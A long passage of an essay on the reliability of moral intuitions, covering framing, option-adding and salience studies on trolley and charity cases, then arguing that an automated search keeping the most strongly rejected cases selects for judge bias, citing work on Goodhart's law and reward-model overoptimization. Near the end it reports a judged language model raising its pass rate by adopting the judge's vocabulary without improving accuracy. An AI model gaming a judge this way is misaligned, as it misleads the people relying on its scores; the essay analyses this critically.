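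The two sides also disagree about how much unreliability is acceptable. In an earlier exchange, May had argued that framing changes only a minority of moral judgments, and only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, replied that framing effects would be a problem even if that were true. The 2021 article suggests that the acceptable error rate depends on what is at stake. A good deal is at stake in a counterexample, because one verdict is supposed to refute a whole principle.

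### Judging the same case twice

Testing the same people under both frames would show how many switch verdicts, and in which direction. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparisons between groups cannot settle this alone. They studied four kinds of framing effect, showing each participant both frames, and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

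But such experiments need a baseline, because people change their answers even when the frame stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, then asked them again about a week later with only the characters' names changed. The second time, 49% of the ratings were different, and 14% had crossed the midpoint of the scale, from "should" to "should not" or the other way round. In their version of Push, 10% crossed it.

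Few of these people seem to have changed their minds for a reason. In a third round, those who had switched before were more likely than others to switch again. Participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas accounted for only about 19% of the reversals.

If a within-subject experiment with a week's gap found that 14% of verdicts reversed between two frames, the frames might have had no effect, because that many verdicts might have reversed over the week anyway. Comparisons between groups largely avoid this problem, because random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out. For the same reason, Demaree-Cotton's 80% does not include this instability, and some of the verdicts that would have stayed the same under a different frame would still have changed over a week.

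*Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports a figure that looks much worse: 62% of first responses to pairs of morally equivalent cases were inconsistent. The 1,313 participants answered on a six-point scale, and any difference within a pair counted as inconsistent, even 5 versus 6. The average gap was about one point. Some of that is probably the ordinary variation that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong measured.

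People also corrected many of these inconsistencies when they had a second chance. They gave matching answers to 52% of the inconsistent pairs when they saw both cases on one screen, and to 38% when they saw them one after the other. This is some reason not to dismiss moral judgment because of a bad first answer. Still, many inconsistencies remained, including some that participants had acknowledged.

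All of this concerns whether people reverse their verdicts. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, points out that a frame might also change how strong an intuition is. He argues that changes in strength are a problem for philosophers who rely on intuitions, even if people mostly keep the same ones.

Wording effects that change how strongly judges hold a verdict, but not the verdict itself, would be a problem for the search described earlier, which scores a case by averaging the judges' ratings. Suppose every judge finds a sacrifice slightly inappropriate and rates it 3 out of 6. If a gorier description lowers all those ratings to 1, the case's score as a counterexample rises by two points, though every judge's verdict is the same as before. By Demaree-Cotton's measure, the frame determined none of the verdicts. The search would still rank the gory version above one that moved a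 quarter of the judges from mild approval to mild disapproval.

### Effects that failed to replicate

Psychologists once thought that moral judgments were even easier to move than this. Research on *social priming* seemed to show that holding a hot coffee or sitting at a dirty desk could change how people judge others. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, reports that this research has since failed badly to replicate. McDonald and colleagues cite a 2015 meta-analysis of related work on disgust, in which Landy and Goodwin found that bad smells and cleaning products affect moral judgments less than many moral psychologists had claimed.

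The difference in verdicts between the "Jim" and "you" versions of Williams's story has also failed to replicate. Four of Demaree-Cotton's 30 results compare "you" with a named person, but removing them raises the average only from 80% to 81%.

*Reliability of Moral Decision Making* describes a test of wording in trolley cases with 1,040 participants, whose choices did not differ significantly between wordings. One null result doesn't outweigh 146 experiments, but very few of those used anything like a trolley case, so this one is a reason for caution about how far "save" and "kill" would move verdicts on Push. Where the effects are real, expertise does not seem to protect much against them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found order and framing effects that were no smaller in philosophers with relevant expertise than in other people.

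Knobe thinks the failure of priming should change how we understand framing. If surroundings hardly affect moral judgment, it is not unstable in general. People may instead have several stable intuitions that contradict each other. In the disease problem, Knobe feels drawn to the safe programme under one description and to the gamble under the other, but also has the intuition that the description can't change which choice is right. All three intuitions persist together, as a visual illusion does after someone has explained it.

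An automated search could gain little from details of a judge's surroundings, such as a dirty desk. But if Knobe is right, a wording that produces rejections in one group of judges should also produce them in the next, so retesting the case on new people would not reveal that the wording was responsible.

### Adding options to Push

Peter Unger proposed a different way of changing people's minds about Push. He thought the usual verdict was a mistake, and that people would see this if the case offered more choices. In his version, an empty trolley is rolling towards six trapped people. A very heavy man on roller skates stands on a path that crosses the track. You can turn a dial to send him in front of the trolley, which will stop it but kill him. Unger expected most people to say you should do nothing.

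Unger then added two more ways to save the six. One diverts the trolley onto a line where it kills three people, and the other makes it collide with a lighter trolley, killing that trolley's two passengers. He predicted that people would think it better to use the skater than to do nothing when these options were also available.

Alex Wiegmann and Karina Meyer tested this prediction in three online experiments in *When killing the heavy man seems right*. In the first, they used Unger's wording and asked which option one should choose. Even with only two options, 83% chose to send the skater to his death. With four options, 75% chose this and 7.5% chose to do nothing, so among people who chose one of these two, 91% chose to send the skater. The rise from 83% to 91% was not statistically significant, but 83% left little room for a rise.

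The high starting point may be due to Unger ending the options with a tally of the lives saved and taken. Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes an experiment in which the odds of choosing to sacrifice one person for five were nearly 20 times larger when the text gave all the consequences of every option. Multiplying the odds by 20 would raise the share of people making a choice from 20% to 83%. A generator could therefore lead more people to reject the save-the-most principle by leaving out a sentence that readers could have worked out for themselves.

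Wiegmann and Meyer's second experiment used new cases. A train is heading for nine railway workers, and an employee called Carl can push a heavy worker off a bridge to stop it. In the six-option version, Carl can also save the nine by opening a trapdoor under two workers or by using one of three switches, which would kill three, four or five people, or he can do nothing. Participants again judged which option Carl should choose.

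The third experiment used the same two cases, but each participant judged both, half in each order. Wiegmann and Meyer also changed the question for Push. They described pushing as the only way to save the nine and asked whether Carl should do it, yes or no.

| Case | Question | Push the man | Do nothing | Another option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, experiment 2 | Which option? | 56% | 44% | none offered |
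| Six options, experiment 2 | Which option? | 52% | 17% | 30% |
| Push, shown first, experiment 3 | Yes or no? | 29% | 71% | none offered |
| Six options, shown first, experiment 3 | Which option? | 71% | 14% | 14% |
| Push, shown second, experiment 3 | Yes or no? | 74% | 26% | none offered |
| Six options, shown second, experiment 3 | Which option? | 47% | 38% | 15% |

In Wiegmann and Meyer's second experiment, the share of all participants who chose to push fell slightly, from 56% with two options to 52% with six. Their main measure leaves out everyone who chose one of the other rescues. Among the remaining participants, the share who preferred pushing to doing nothing rose significantly, from 56% to 75%. This rise doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about pushing, since people who would have done nothing in Push may have picked a switch when one was available.

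This matters a lot for the save-the-most principle, because someone who uses a switch and kills five people has rejected the principle's answer as much as someone who does nothing. When answers are counted this way, the extra options in the second experiment did not increase agreement with the principle.

The gap was larger in the third experiment. Among people who saw Push first, 29% endorsed pushing. Among those who saw the six-option version first, 60 chose pushing and 12 chose to do nothing, so 83% of these 72 preferred pushing. But that figure again leaves out people who chose other options, 12 in this case, and the two groups answered different kinds of question. The format alone may account for much of the gap, since 56% chose pushing in the second experiment, where people answered Push by choosing from a list of two options.

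Neither problem affects the comparison between the two groups' answers to Push, because both groups read the same text and answered the same yes-or-no question. Of those who saw Push first, 29% said that Carl should push the man, compared with 74% of those who had just read the six-option version. This 45-point difference is larger than any effect in Demaree-Cotton's survey, and it appeared in a case that earlier experiments had found resistant to changes of order. Verdicts on Push may change little after other two-option trolley cases but substantially after the right six-option one.

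Judging Push first also affected verdicts on the six-option version, though less strongly. Among people who chose between pushing and doing nothing in that version, 56% of those who had already judged Push preferred pushing, compared with 83% of those who saw the six-option version first.

In an independent test reported in *To push or not to push*, Weijers (2015) gave 468 students a version of Push with two, three or five options. In every version, he told them that the pedestrian pushes the man and asked whether this was morally permissible. 41.8% of students said yes when there were two options, and a clear majority did when there were five. The three- and five-option versions both differed significantly from the two-option version, but not from each other.

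A reader of Weijers's post suggested that the cause was a *decoy effect*, in which people like an option better because a plainly worse version of it is also available. One of the five options was to push a man who was holding another man, killing both, which makes pushing only one look good by comparison. But the three-option version had no such decoy and still raised approval, so this can't be the whole explanation. Weijers also asked only whether pushing is permissible, which is a weaker claim than the save-the-most principle makes.

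Weijers's starting figure of 41.8% who thought pushing permissible is more than double the 11% to 18% in earlier studies he cites. Some of the variation between studies may come from the wording of the question. *Wording effects in moral judgments* reports that people call acts "wrong" or "inappropriate" more readily than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". The counterexample depends on the claim that most people reject pushing, so its support may vary with how the question is asked.

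Unger thinks extra options make pushing look better because they make people think harder about how to reduce harm. Wiegmann and Meyer similarly suggest that a complicated case forces people to deliberate instead of reacting automatically. They also suggest that a list of options with different death tolls draws attention to the numbers, which are easier to compare than the ways people die. Or people may feel that with so many ways to intervene, one of them must be right, and then find it hard to justify any except the one with the fewest deaths.

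Research on comparing cases gives some support to the explanation about numbers. *Moral preference reversals* describes experiments in which people rated killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one indirectly to save a few when they judged the two acts separately. The ranking reversed when they judged the acts side by side. That would make sense if the number of people saved is hard to evaluate alone but easy to compare.

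These findings don't show which verdict to trust. Wiegmann and Meyer note that utilitarians can say that two options are too few for people to see the case clearly, while their opponents can say that six options corrupt people's moral judgment. The effect of order also need not be a mistake. Someone who reads the six-option version first may notice a good reason to push and then apply it to Push.

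But the same device can create or remove a counterexample. A program rewarded for refuting the save-the-most principle could show judges Push alone with a yes-or-no question, and 71% of Wiegmann and Meyer's participants would have rejected pushing the man off the bridge. A program rewarded for defending the principle could show them the six-option version first, and only 26% would have rejected the same act.

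## Salience and vividness in verdicts about helping strangers

The idea of adding options to Push comes from Unger's *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), a book about what people owe to strangers. Unger argues that verdicts on refusals to help depend largely on *salience*, or how strongly someone's need draws and holds attention. If Unger is right, an automated search could turn judges against a principle about charity without changing who needs help, how many people are in danger, or what it would cost to save them.

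### The Vintage Sedan and the Envelope

In the Vintage Sedan case, you own an old Mercedes, your one luxury, which you have restored to mint condition. You meet a man who cut his leg on rusty barbed wire while trespassing in a field to watch birds. His life isn't in danger, but he will lose the leg unless you drive him to a hospital fifty miles away. His blood would soak your leather seats, and restoring the car would cost over $5,000. You drive off, and he loses the leg.

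In the Envelope case, you get a letter from UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund. You correctly believe that unless you send $100, over thirty more children will die soon. You throw the letter away, and the children die.

Unger reports that most people think driving away was very seriously wrong and throwing away the letter wasn't wrong at all. People's behaviour fits the lenient verdict. Almost every month in 1993, UNICEF's American fundraising committee wrote to more than 450,000 people who were more likely than average to answer such appeals, and just under 1% of them gave anything.

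These verdicts are odd, because at least five things seem to make throwing away the letter worse. Helping the wounded man would cost over fifty times as much. More than thirty people suffer if you ignore the letter, but only one does if you drive away. The children die, whereas the man loses a leg. He is an educated adult largely responsible for his own trouble, while small children aren't responsible for theirs. He also got hurt while trespassing, whereas the children did nothing wrong.

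Unger asks readers to assume that neither refusal has further bad effects and that you refuse both times to protect your finances. Readers therefore can't excuse the refusal in the Envelope by arguing that children saved today will worsen overpopulation later. But some may not believe that $100 saves thirty children, a figure based on an estimate of $3 per child that Unger conceded might be too low. These readers may be excusing a refusal to make a much less effective donation.

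### Conspicuous need

According to Unger, people judge the refusals differently mainly because the man's need is conspicuous and the children's isn't. A need can be easy to see without being conspicuous. Passers-by may clearly see that someone in shabby clothes lying in a gloomy New York street needs help, yet pay little attention. They would pay more attention to a well-dressed person in trouble in a place where they didn't expect it.

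The two cases differ in many other ways, so Unger tries out other explanations with variants. In each of these, you refuse to help:

| Case | What is different | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| CB Radios | The wounded man calls you by radio from ten miles away | Seriously wrong |
| The Long Drive | You meet the wounded man in Bolivia, and he is Bolivian | Abominable |
| The Bungalow Compound | You are on holiday in Haiti, and some of the dying children are a few feet away, behind a wall | Not wrong |
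| The Emergency Envelope | A hurricane has suddenly endangered children who were doing well | Not wrong |
| The Super Express Fund | A phone call and $500 would save a child who will otherwise die very soon | Not wrong |

In the two cases where people condemn a failure to help, one person's need stands out. Distance can't fully explain the verdicts, since people condemn you for abandoning a man ten miles away and excuse you for ignoring children behind the garden wall. Nationality, sudden disaster and urgency don't match the verdicts either.

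These comparisons don't isolate distance, though. The children behind the wall are still anonymous and numerous, and you can still reach them only through a charity. Any of these factors might keep the verdict lenient even if distance did matter.

The evidence is also informal. Unger put the cases to students, colleagues and friends "informally and intermittently". A psychologist offered graduate students the design of proper experiments as a dissertation topic, but none took it.

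Nobody measured salience separately from the verdicts. In the African Earthquake case, an anthropology student takes a billionaire's jet to fly medicine to a village the student knows well, causing over a million dollars in damage to the jet. Most people condemn this, although they approve of taking a billionaire's yacht to rescue a drowning woman, which also causes over a million dollars in damage. Unger suggests that the village no longer stands out because the student has heard on the radio about thousands of other stricken villages. That may be right, but the main evidence that the village no longer stands out is that people condemn the student.

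### Futility thinking

Unger also tries to explain why salience has this effect. If people knew only that someone was in great need, they would think there was a strong reason to help. But they also know that very many others will go on suffering whatever they do, so they come to think of the people they could help mainly as members of that overwhelming group. Saving thirty children then seems like taking a drop out of an ocean, so they conclude they have no strong reason to do it. Unger calls this *futility thinking*. A conspicuous need can interrupt it by making people think about the person in trouble instead of the group.

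Futility thinking is bad reasoning. The children you can't save don't make it any less important to save the thirty you can.

Unger's best illustration is set in an imaginary world where almost everyone lives decently. You discover a village deep in the Amazon rainforest where ten people will soon die of a curable disease. Nobody believes you, so you steal a million dollars from a billionaire and use it to save them. Most people approve. They still approve if there are three such villages and you can reach only one. But if there are three hundred, so that nearly 3,000 other people die anyway, most people condemn the theft, even though it still saves ten lives and costs a million dollars.

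According to Unger, things other than salience can also interrupt futility thinking. People approve of stealing a billionaire's antique key, and badly damaging it, to find one of ten bombs hidden in busy airports, although they don't know who the bomb would have killed. Unger attributes this to "dramatic trouble", since bombs are exciting in a way that measles isn't. Adding drama makes the theory more plausible as psychology but harder to test, because a verdict that salience doesn't explain can be put down to drama.

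People may also have a better reason than futility for the lenient verdict. If thirty dying children oblige you to send $100 today, another thirty will oblige you to send $100 tomorrow, and the demands will stop only when you have little left. Helping the wounded man costs a lot, but only once. Perhaps people excuse the refusal in the Envelope because they sense that the same argument would apply again and again. Unger calls this "repeatability thinking" and treats it as another distortion. But if there is a limit to what morality can demand over a lifetime, people who think this way are noticing something relevant.

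### Which verdict is mistaken?

The dispute is about three claims that can't all be true:

1. Driving away from the wounded man is seriously wrong.
2. Throwing away the letter isn't wrong.
3. No difference between the cases makes throwing away the letter morally better than driving away.

*Preservationism* is Unger's name for the view that our verdicts on particular cases almost always reflect our deepest moral values. Preservationists keep both verdicts and reject the third claim, so they need to find a morally relevant difference between the cases. Unger defends *Liberationism*, which holds that many of our verdicts come from psychological habits that have little to do with those values. Liberationists reject the second claim and conclude that throwing away the letter is seriously wrong. One could also reject the first claim and say that both refusals are acceptable, a position Unger calls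 *Negativism*.

Unger's evidence about salience is a problem for Preservationists. If people's verdicts depend on which need catches their attention, we have less reason to think they have detected a morally relevant difference. But this evidence isn't enough to decide between Liberationism and Negativism. Salience could make people see how bad it is to abandon someone, or it could make them exaggerate how bad it is.

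Unger admits that logic doesn't settle this, but says we have more than logic to go on and calls Negativism "repellently implausible". Most people would agree, since hardly anyone thinks it is fine to let a man lose his leg to protect some upholstery. But that conviction is an intuition about a case where the need is highly conspicuous. Unger also relies on more general judgments, such as that a moral reason doesn't weaken with distance. Those may be less vulnerable to salience, but many people also find it obvious that they may spend their earnings as they like.

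Vividness helps in some ordinary situations and misleads in others. A hospital manager may know that a ward is short of nurses but not appreciate how bad the shortage is until visiting. The visit may lead to a better decision even if the manager learns no new facts from it. But if the manager visits only one ward, that ward may get nurses that another ward needed more.

Vividness seems most likely to mislead when we have to choose between people and can see only some of them. In the Vintage Sedan, the choice is between a man's leg and the price of some upholstery. Paying attention to the man doesn't seem to make us overlook anything important. That gives some support to the harsh verdict, and so to Unger.

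How bad an act is also differs from how blameworthy the person is. Most people would find it hard to drive away from someone who was bleeding and asking for help, so a person who does it seems unusually callous, while almost everyone throws away charity letters. Unger agrees that this can matter when we decide whom to praise or condemn, but thinks it distracts from how bad the act is. Before the American Civil War, many white Southerners saw nothing wrong with owning slaves but would have been shocked by someone who punched a stranger for no reason, even though slaveholding was much worse. The comparison is fair, but when judges in a search rate an act as "very wrong", they may partly be rating the person who did it.

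In the last chapter of his book, Unger argues that what counts as "wrong" depends on the standards in force in a conversation, a bit like what counts as "tall", which makes it less clear what anyone is wrong about. On this view, everyday standards are lenient, so someone who says over breakfast that it's fine to throw away the letter is speaking truly. Feldman (1998), in a review also titled *Living High and Letting Die*, objects that this undermines the book's main point. Even the "stingiest tightwad" could agree that very strict standards require us to give, and still keep the money. Feldman does think most of us should give far more than we do.

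If Unger is right about the word "wrong", a vivid description might merely lead judges to apply stricter standards. They could then truthfully call the same refusal to help wrong after reading a vivid version and acceptable after reading a bland one. Their verdict on the vivid version wouldn't refute someone who had called such refusals acceptable by everyday standards.

### Kamm's replies and Singer's defence

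The philosopher Frances Kamm has written several replies to Unger. Kamm's review, also called *Living High and Letting Die* (1999), shows how much depends on the argument about method. By Kamm's account, Unger wants to prove in turn that we must give up a great deal of property to prevent suffering and death, that we may impose such losses on others, that we may kill some people to prevent more deaths, and that we must even kill ourselves to do so. Opponents usually cite intuitive verdicts as evidence against such claims, so Unger needs to show that those verdicts are worthless as evidence.

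In *Rescue and Harm* (1999), Kamm asks how much we must sacrifice for strangers, whether their distance from us matters, and how we should reason about such questions. Kamm has also compared Unger's method to Kahneman and Tversky's framing experiments. In the cases with several options, Unger tries to change people's verdict on an act by altering features of the context that Unger considers irrelevant. Changing "saved" to "die" in Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem didn't show which programme was better, and it is hard to see why adding trolleys should show that pushing the heavy man is right.

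This objection seems correct. If irrelevant changes can move a verdict, we have reason to distrust it both before and after the change. But Preservationists need to defend the original verdict, and the objection gives them no way to do so. Liberationists can also reply that they aren't just choosing the answer they prefer, because they can explain the error in one condition as futility thinking. The objection is therefore stronger against the several-option cases than against the Amazon villages, where we can identify a bad inference.

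Kamm also argues that distance may matter. In one pair of cases, you are visiting a foreign country where many children are drowning, and only you can help. You can save one of them by putting $500 into a machine. In one case the children are close to you, and in the other they are in a distant part of the country. Kamm thinks you have a stronger duty to save a child who is close. The pair removes several differences that make the Bungalow Compound hard to interpret, including the charity and the other potential donors. Salience is harder to remove, because nearby children will also be more conspicuous unless the description somehow hides them from view.

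A review of Kamm's later book *Intricate Ethics* highlights Kamm's claim that anyone who denies that distance matters must also reject many other common intuitions. For example, people seem to have a greater responsibility to deal with threats that are near them, or near equipment they control. If your boat is moored beside a drowning swimmer, you may seem to have a special duty to let someone use it, even if you are far away yourself. This makes Liberationism harder to accept, but perhaps not by much. A general bias towards nearby things could produce all of these intuitions, so they may not be independent evidence.

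In *On the Appeal to Intuitions in Ethics*, Peter Singer sides with Unger. He describes the book as the most serious challenge yet to testing moral theories against intuitions, and calls Unger's explanations "devastating" for that practice. Unger was building on Singer's 1972 argument that if you would ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in a shallow pond, you should also give money to save children overseas. The argument rests on the principle that we ought to prevent bad things when we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable importance.

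Singer (2005) makes a broader case against relying on common intuitions. He cites James Rachels' complaint that philosophers often become "orthodoxy's most sophisticated defenders" by assuming that the social consensus is right and then looking for a theory to justify it. He also argues that if our intuitions are left over from evolution, it isn't clear why we should give them any weight. Our ancestors lived in small groups and could do nothing for people on other continents, so it wouldn't be surprising if we cared too little about people far away.

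But evolution could equally explain why we are quick to condemn someone who abandons a person nearby. If an evolutionary origin discredits the lenient verdict on the Envelope, it seems to discredit the harsh verdict on the Vintage Sedan too. Singer can avoid this problem by defending the general principle without relying on the pond, but then fewer people would probably accept it.

### Experiments on distance and identifiable victims

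Nearness usually comes with other factors that might affect a verdict. People near us are more likely to belong to the same group, we are more likely to see their trouble for ourselves, and we can often help them more effectively. In *Deconfounding Distance Effects in Judgments of Moral Obligation* (2013), Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann reported five experiments in which they tried to separate distance from these factors. They asked people about obligations to help strangers in need and found that distance made no difference once they had isolated it. They used Bayesian statistics as well as the usual tests, which allowed them to measure the evidence that distance had no effect.

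This result counts against the claim that ordinary people treat distance as important in itself. It doesn't show that distance is morally irrelevant, because people could be overlooking something. But Kamm's argument relies on common intuitions, so it loses some support if people don't have those intuitions.

Kamm's claim about equipment needs a separate test. *Spatial distance, availability of means, and moral obligation judgments* (Nagel and Waldmann, 2013) tested whether it matters how close an agent's means of helping are to the victim. It compared people who judged cases one at a time with people who judged them side by side, using an otherwise identical procedure. Having the means of helping close to the victim can increase people's sense of obligation. This finding is nearer to Kamm's claim, but equipment close to a victim is also usually more effective, and effectiveness is an uncontroversial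 reason to help.

Psychologists have tested salience more directly by studying the *identifiable victim effect*, the tendency to give more to one particular person than to a larger group described with statistics. In the best-known experiments, which Small, Loewenstein and Slovic published in 2007 as *Sympathy and Callousness*, participants received $5 for filling in a survey and could then donate some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14 and those who read both gave $1.43.

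People gave less to Rokia when they knew how many others needed help, as futility thinking would predict, even though she was just as poor and the donation was worth just as much to her.

The researchers also tried telling people about the effect before asking for money. Donations to Rokia fell, while donations to the people in the statistics hardly rose, so participants who learned about the inconsistency became more consistent by giving less. Unger would presumably say that they had corrected the wrong response, while a Negativist could say that they had stopped being manipulated.

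Later research gives reasons to doubt how large the effect is, or whether this version of it exists. In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between having an identifiable victim and helping. With two groups of equal size, a correlation of *r* converts to Cohen's *d*, the measure McDonald and colleagues used for framing effects, by the formula

*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²)

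which gives about 0.10. That is half of what psychologists conventionally call a small effect. The effect was larger when the victim was a single poor child shown in a photograph.

Maier and colleagues repeated two of the original experiments with 1,004 participants and published the results in 2023. They found no difference between giving to Rokia and giving to the people in the statistics, and no effect of teaching participants about the bias. So although the 2007 figures fit futility thinking, they are weak evidence for it.

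These experiments don't rule out a strong effect of salience on verdicts about the Vintage Sedan. They measure donations, and someone can give money to Rokia without thinking it would be wrong to refuse. A paragraph about a hungry girl is also less gripping than a bleeding man at the side of the road. But the verdicts on Unger's two cases differ greatly, and the experiments give little reason to think that salience alone could produce such a large difference.

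### Raising rejection through salience alone

Suppose someone proposes the *optional-giving principle*, that it is never wrong to ignore a charity's request for money. The Vintage Sedan can't refute it, because the wounded man isn't a charity. A counterexample would have to be a charitable appeal that people think it is wrong to ignore.

A search for counterexamples might begin with a bland case. Dana gets a letter from a charity and knows that sending $100 would save a child who will otherwise die, but throws the letter away. Judges rate this from 1 (not wrong at all) to 6 (seriously wrong), and a rating of 4 or more counts as rejecting the principle's answer. Suppose 20% of judges reject it.

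The generator now writes variations. It names the child Amina, makes her four years old, and describes her cracked lips and the spoon she is too weak to hold. It also mentions the sound of the letter dropping into the bin. Dana still knows the same important facts, the donation still costs $100, and it would still save exactly one child. If these details raise the score, the program will keep them and have the generator add more.

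If judges' attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect of *d* = 0.10, the average from Lee and Feeley's analysis, would raise the share who reject the principle's answer from 20% to about 23%. An effect of 0.50 would raise it to 37%, and getting a majority would take an effect of about 0.84. So naming the child probably wouldn't be enough to get a majority. That would require descriptions that work much better than the typical ones in published experiments, or a combination of several that each work a little.

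If judges condemned Dana in the vivid case but not in the bland one, the result would be hard to interpret. A Liberationist could say that judges forgot a child was dying when they read the bland case, and saw from the vivid one that the optional-giving principle is false. A defender of the principle could say that the detail about cracked lips had upset them. The defender could also write a new version in which 10,000 other children in Amina's region will die this month whatever Dana does. If Unger is right about futility thinking, fewer judges would then condemn Dana, though Amina needs the $100 just as much.

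It would also be difficult to make the program change only salience. If Dana watches a video of Amina before throwing the letter away, Dana may seem more callous, and judges may give a higher rating for that reason. If Amina's mother sits crying by the bed, the case is more vivid, but it also includes a second person Dana could have helped.

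## Why searching for the strongest rejection selects for error

Nobody has to design a program to mislead judges for it to fill cases with details like Amina's cracked lips. That follows from keeping whatever they reject most strongly:

1. Judges' verdicts contain error, so judges reject some cases more strongly than the principle's answer deserves and others less strongly.
2. Part of this error depends on things the program can change, such as wording, order, added options and vivid detail.
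3. The program keeps the cases that judges reject most strongly.
4. So the cases it keeps contain more error in favour of rejection, on average, than cases picked at random.

The framing experiments support the claims about error, and the program keeps the most rejected cases by design. But the conclusion also requires the error to differ from case to case. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. If judges were equally harsh about every case, they would reject too many answers, but the program would still pick the same cases.

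Some of the error is luck. Suppose 20 judges rate each case, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A case's average rating will typically be off by about a third of a point, but the luckiest of 100,000 cases will score about 1.5 points too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of selection to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. A second group of judges would expose the luck, because they would be unlikely to err on the same cases. But they would not catch an error caused by wording that misleads both groups.

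### Moral fault and bias in a score

Let *V* be how strongly judges reject the principle's answer in a case, and split it into two parts:

*V* = *M* + *B*

*M* is *moral fault*, or how strongly judges would reject the answer if they responded only to what is wrong with it. *B* is *bias*, meaning everything else that raises or lowers the score. Both are measured relative to the average case, so each has a mean of zero. If they are independent and follow bell curves, the expected fault in a case with score *v* is

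E[*M* | *V* = *v*] = *v* · var(*M*) / (var(*M*) + var(*B*))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the same formula for reward models. It divides a high score between fault and bias according to how much each varies across cases. If they vary equally, half of any high score is bias. If the variance of bias is three times as large, three quarters of the score is bias.

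The table shows the expected top score after a program tries different numbers of cases, assuming fault and bias each have a standard deviation of 1. The last column is for a principle that is right about every case, so only bias varies.

| Cases tried | Top score | Fault in the top case | Bias in the top case | Top score if the principle is always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
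| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

Trying more cases is worthwhile here because the program finds cases in which the principle goes more badly wrong, but the bias in the top score grows just as fast. Even a principle with no counterexamples gets a top score of 4.4 after 100,000 cases, nearly as high as the 4.6 that a faulty principle gets after 1,000. A strong rejection is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many cases the program tried.

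### Why extreme scores can be mostly bias

The even split in the table depends on bias following a bell curve, where only about one value in a billion is more than six standard deviations above the average. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, extreme values are still uncommon, but much less so. Wealth is an example, since a few people have many thousands of times more than the average.

Suppose fault still follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Bias is usually close to zero, but one case in 10,000 contains a trick of presentation that adds 8 points. If a program tries 100,000 cases, about ten will contain a trick. The highest score among the others should be about 4.4, so the cases with tricks will take roughly the top ten places. Their average fault will be zero, the same as for cases picked at random, because the trick is unrelated to fault.

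*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. Suppose a score is the sum of true value and independent error, and we keep only candidates that score above some threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, then as the threshold rises without limit, the expected true value of the candidates we keep falls back to the average across all candidates. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising instead.

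Selecting for the highest score can also be worse than not selecting at all. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that when errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, the score and the true goal can become negatively correlated among the top candidates. By their rule of thumb for such errors, a score that has a 0.99 correlation with the goal could do harm if it is used to select less than the top 14% of candidates. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, and a counterexample search might be far more selective, keeping one case in 100,000.

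We don't know whether bias in moral verdicts has heavy tails. Framing effects are modest on average, but showing people the six-option version before Push moved their verdicts by 45 percentage points, so a few presentations may have far larger effects than most. However, a rating scale has a maximum, which limits how much any single trick can add, and wording probably matters less where people hold strong opinions. The maximum might also leave many cases tied at the top rating, and the program couldn't tell them apart. Kwa and colleagues found that two reward models' scores mostly looked light-tailed, but this is weak evidence about people.

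Another assumption is that the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption and finds that the outcome also depends on how the two are related. In moral cases they probably are related, because wording can matter more in difficult dilemmas, which are also the cases where it is least clear whether the principle is at fault.

Even without heavy tails, a program that is free to reword cases can produce mostly bias. Rewording a case doesn't change the moral facts, so *M* stays the same. If the effects of wording follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of 1,000 wordings will raise the score by about 3.2 standard deviations of those effects, all of it bias. Rewording is also likely to be easier than inventing a new moral problem.

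Wahi describes something similar in a system where one language model judged another's work. An automatic revision of the judged model's instructions led it to use the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of its explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

### When genuine counterexamples are rare

Bias matters more when most of the generated cases aren't counterexamples. Suppose 1% of 10,000 cases are genuine, meaning that the principle really does give the wrong answer. Judges reject its answer in 90% of those cases and, by mistake, in 20% of the rest:

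- Of the 100 genuine cases, judges reject the principle's answer in 90.
- Of the other 9,900 cases, they reject its answer in 1,980.

Only 90 of the 2,070 rejected cases are genuine, or about 4%. In general,

share genuine = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of all cases that are genuine, *s* is how often judges reject genuine cases and *f* is how often they reject the others. Rejection is still some evidence, since it raises the chance that a case is genuine from 1% to 4%. But for half of the rejected cases to be genuine, *f* would have to fall from 20% to about 0.9%. Making judges better at spotting genuine cases would hardly help. Even if they caught every one, the share would still be under 5%.

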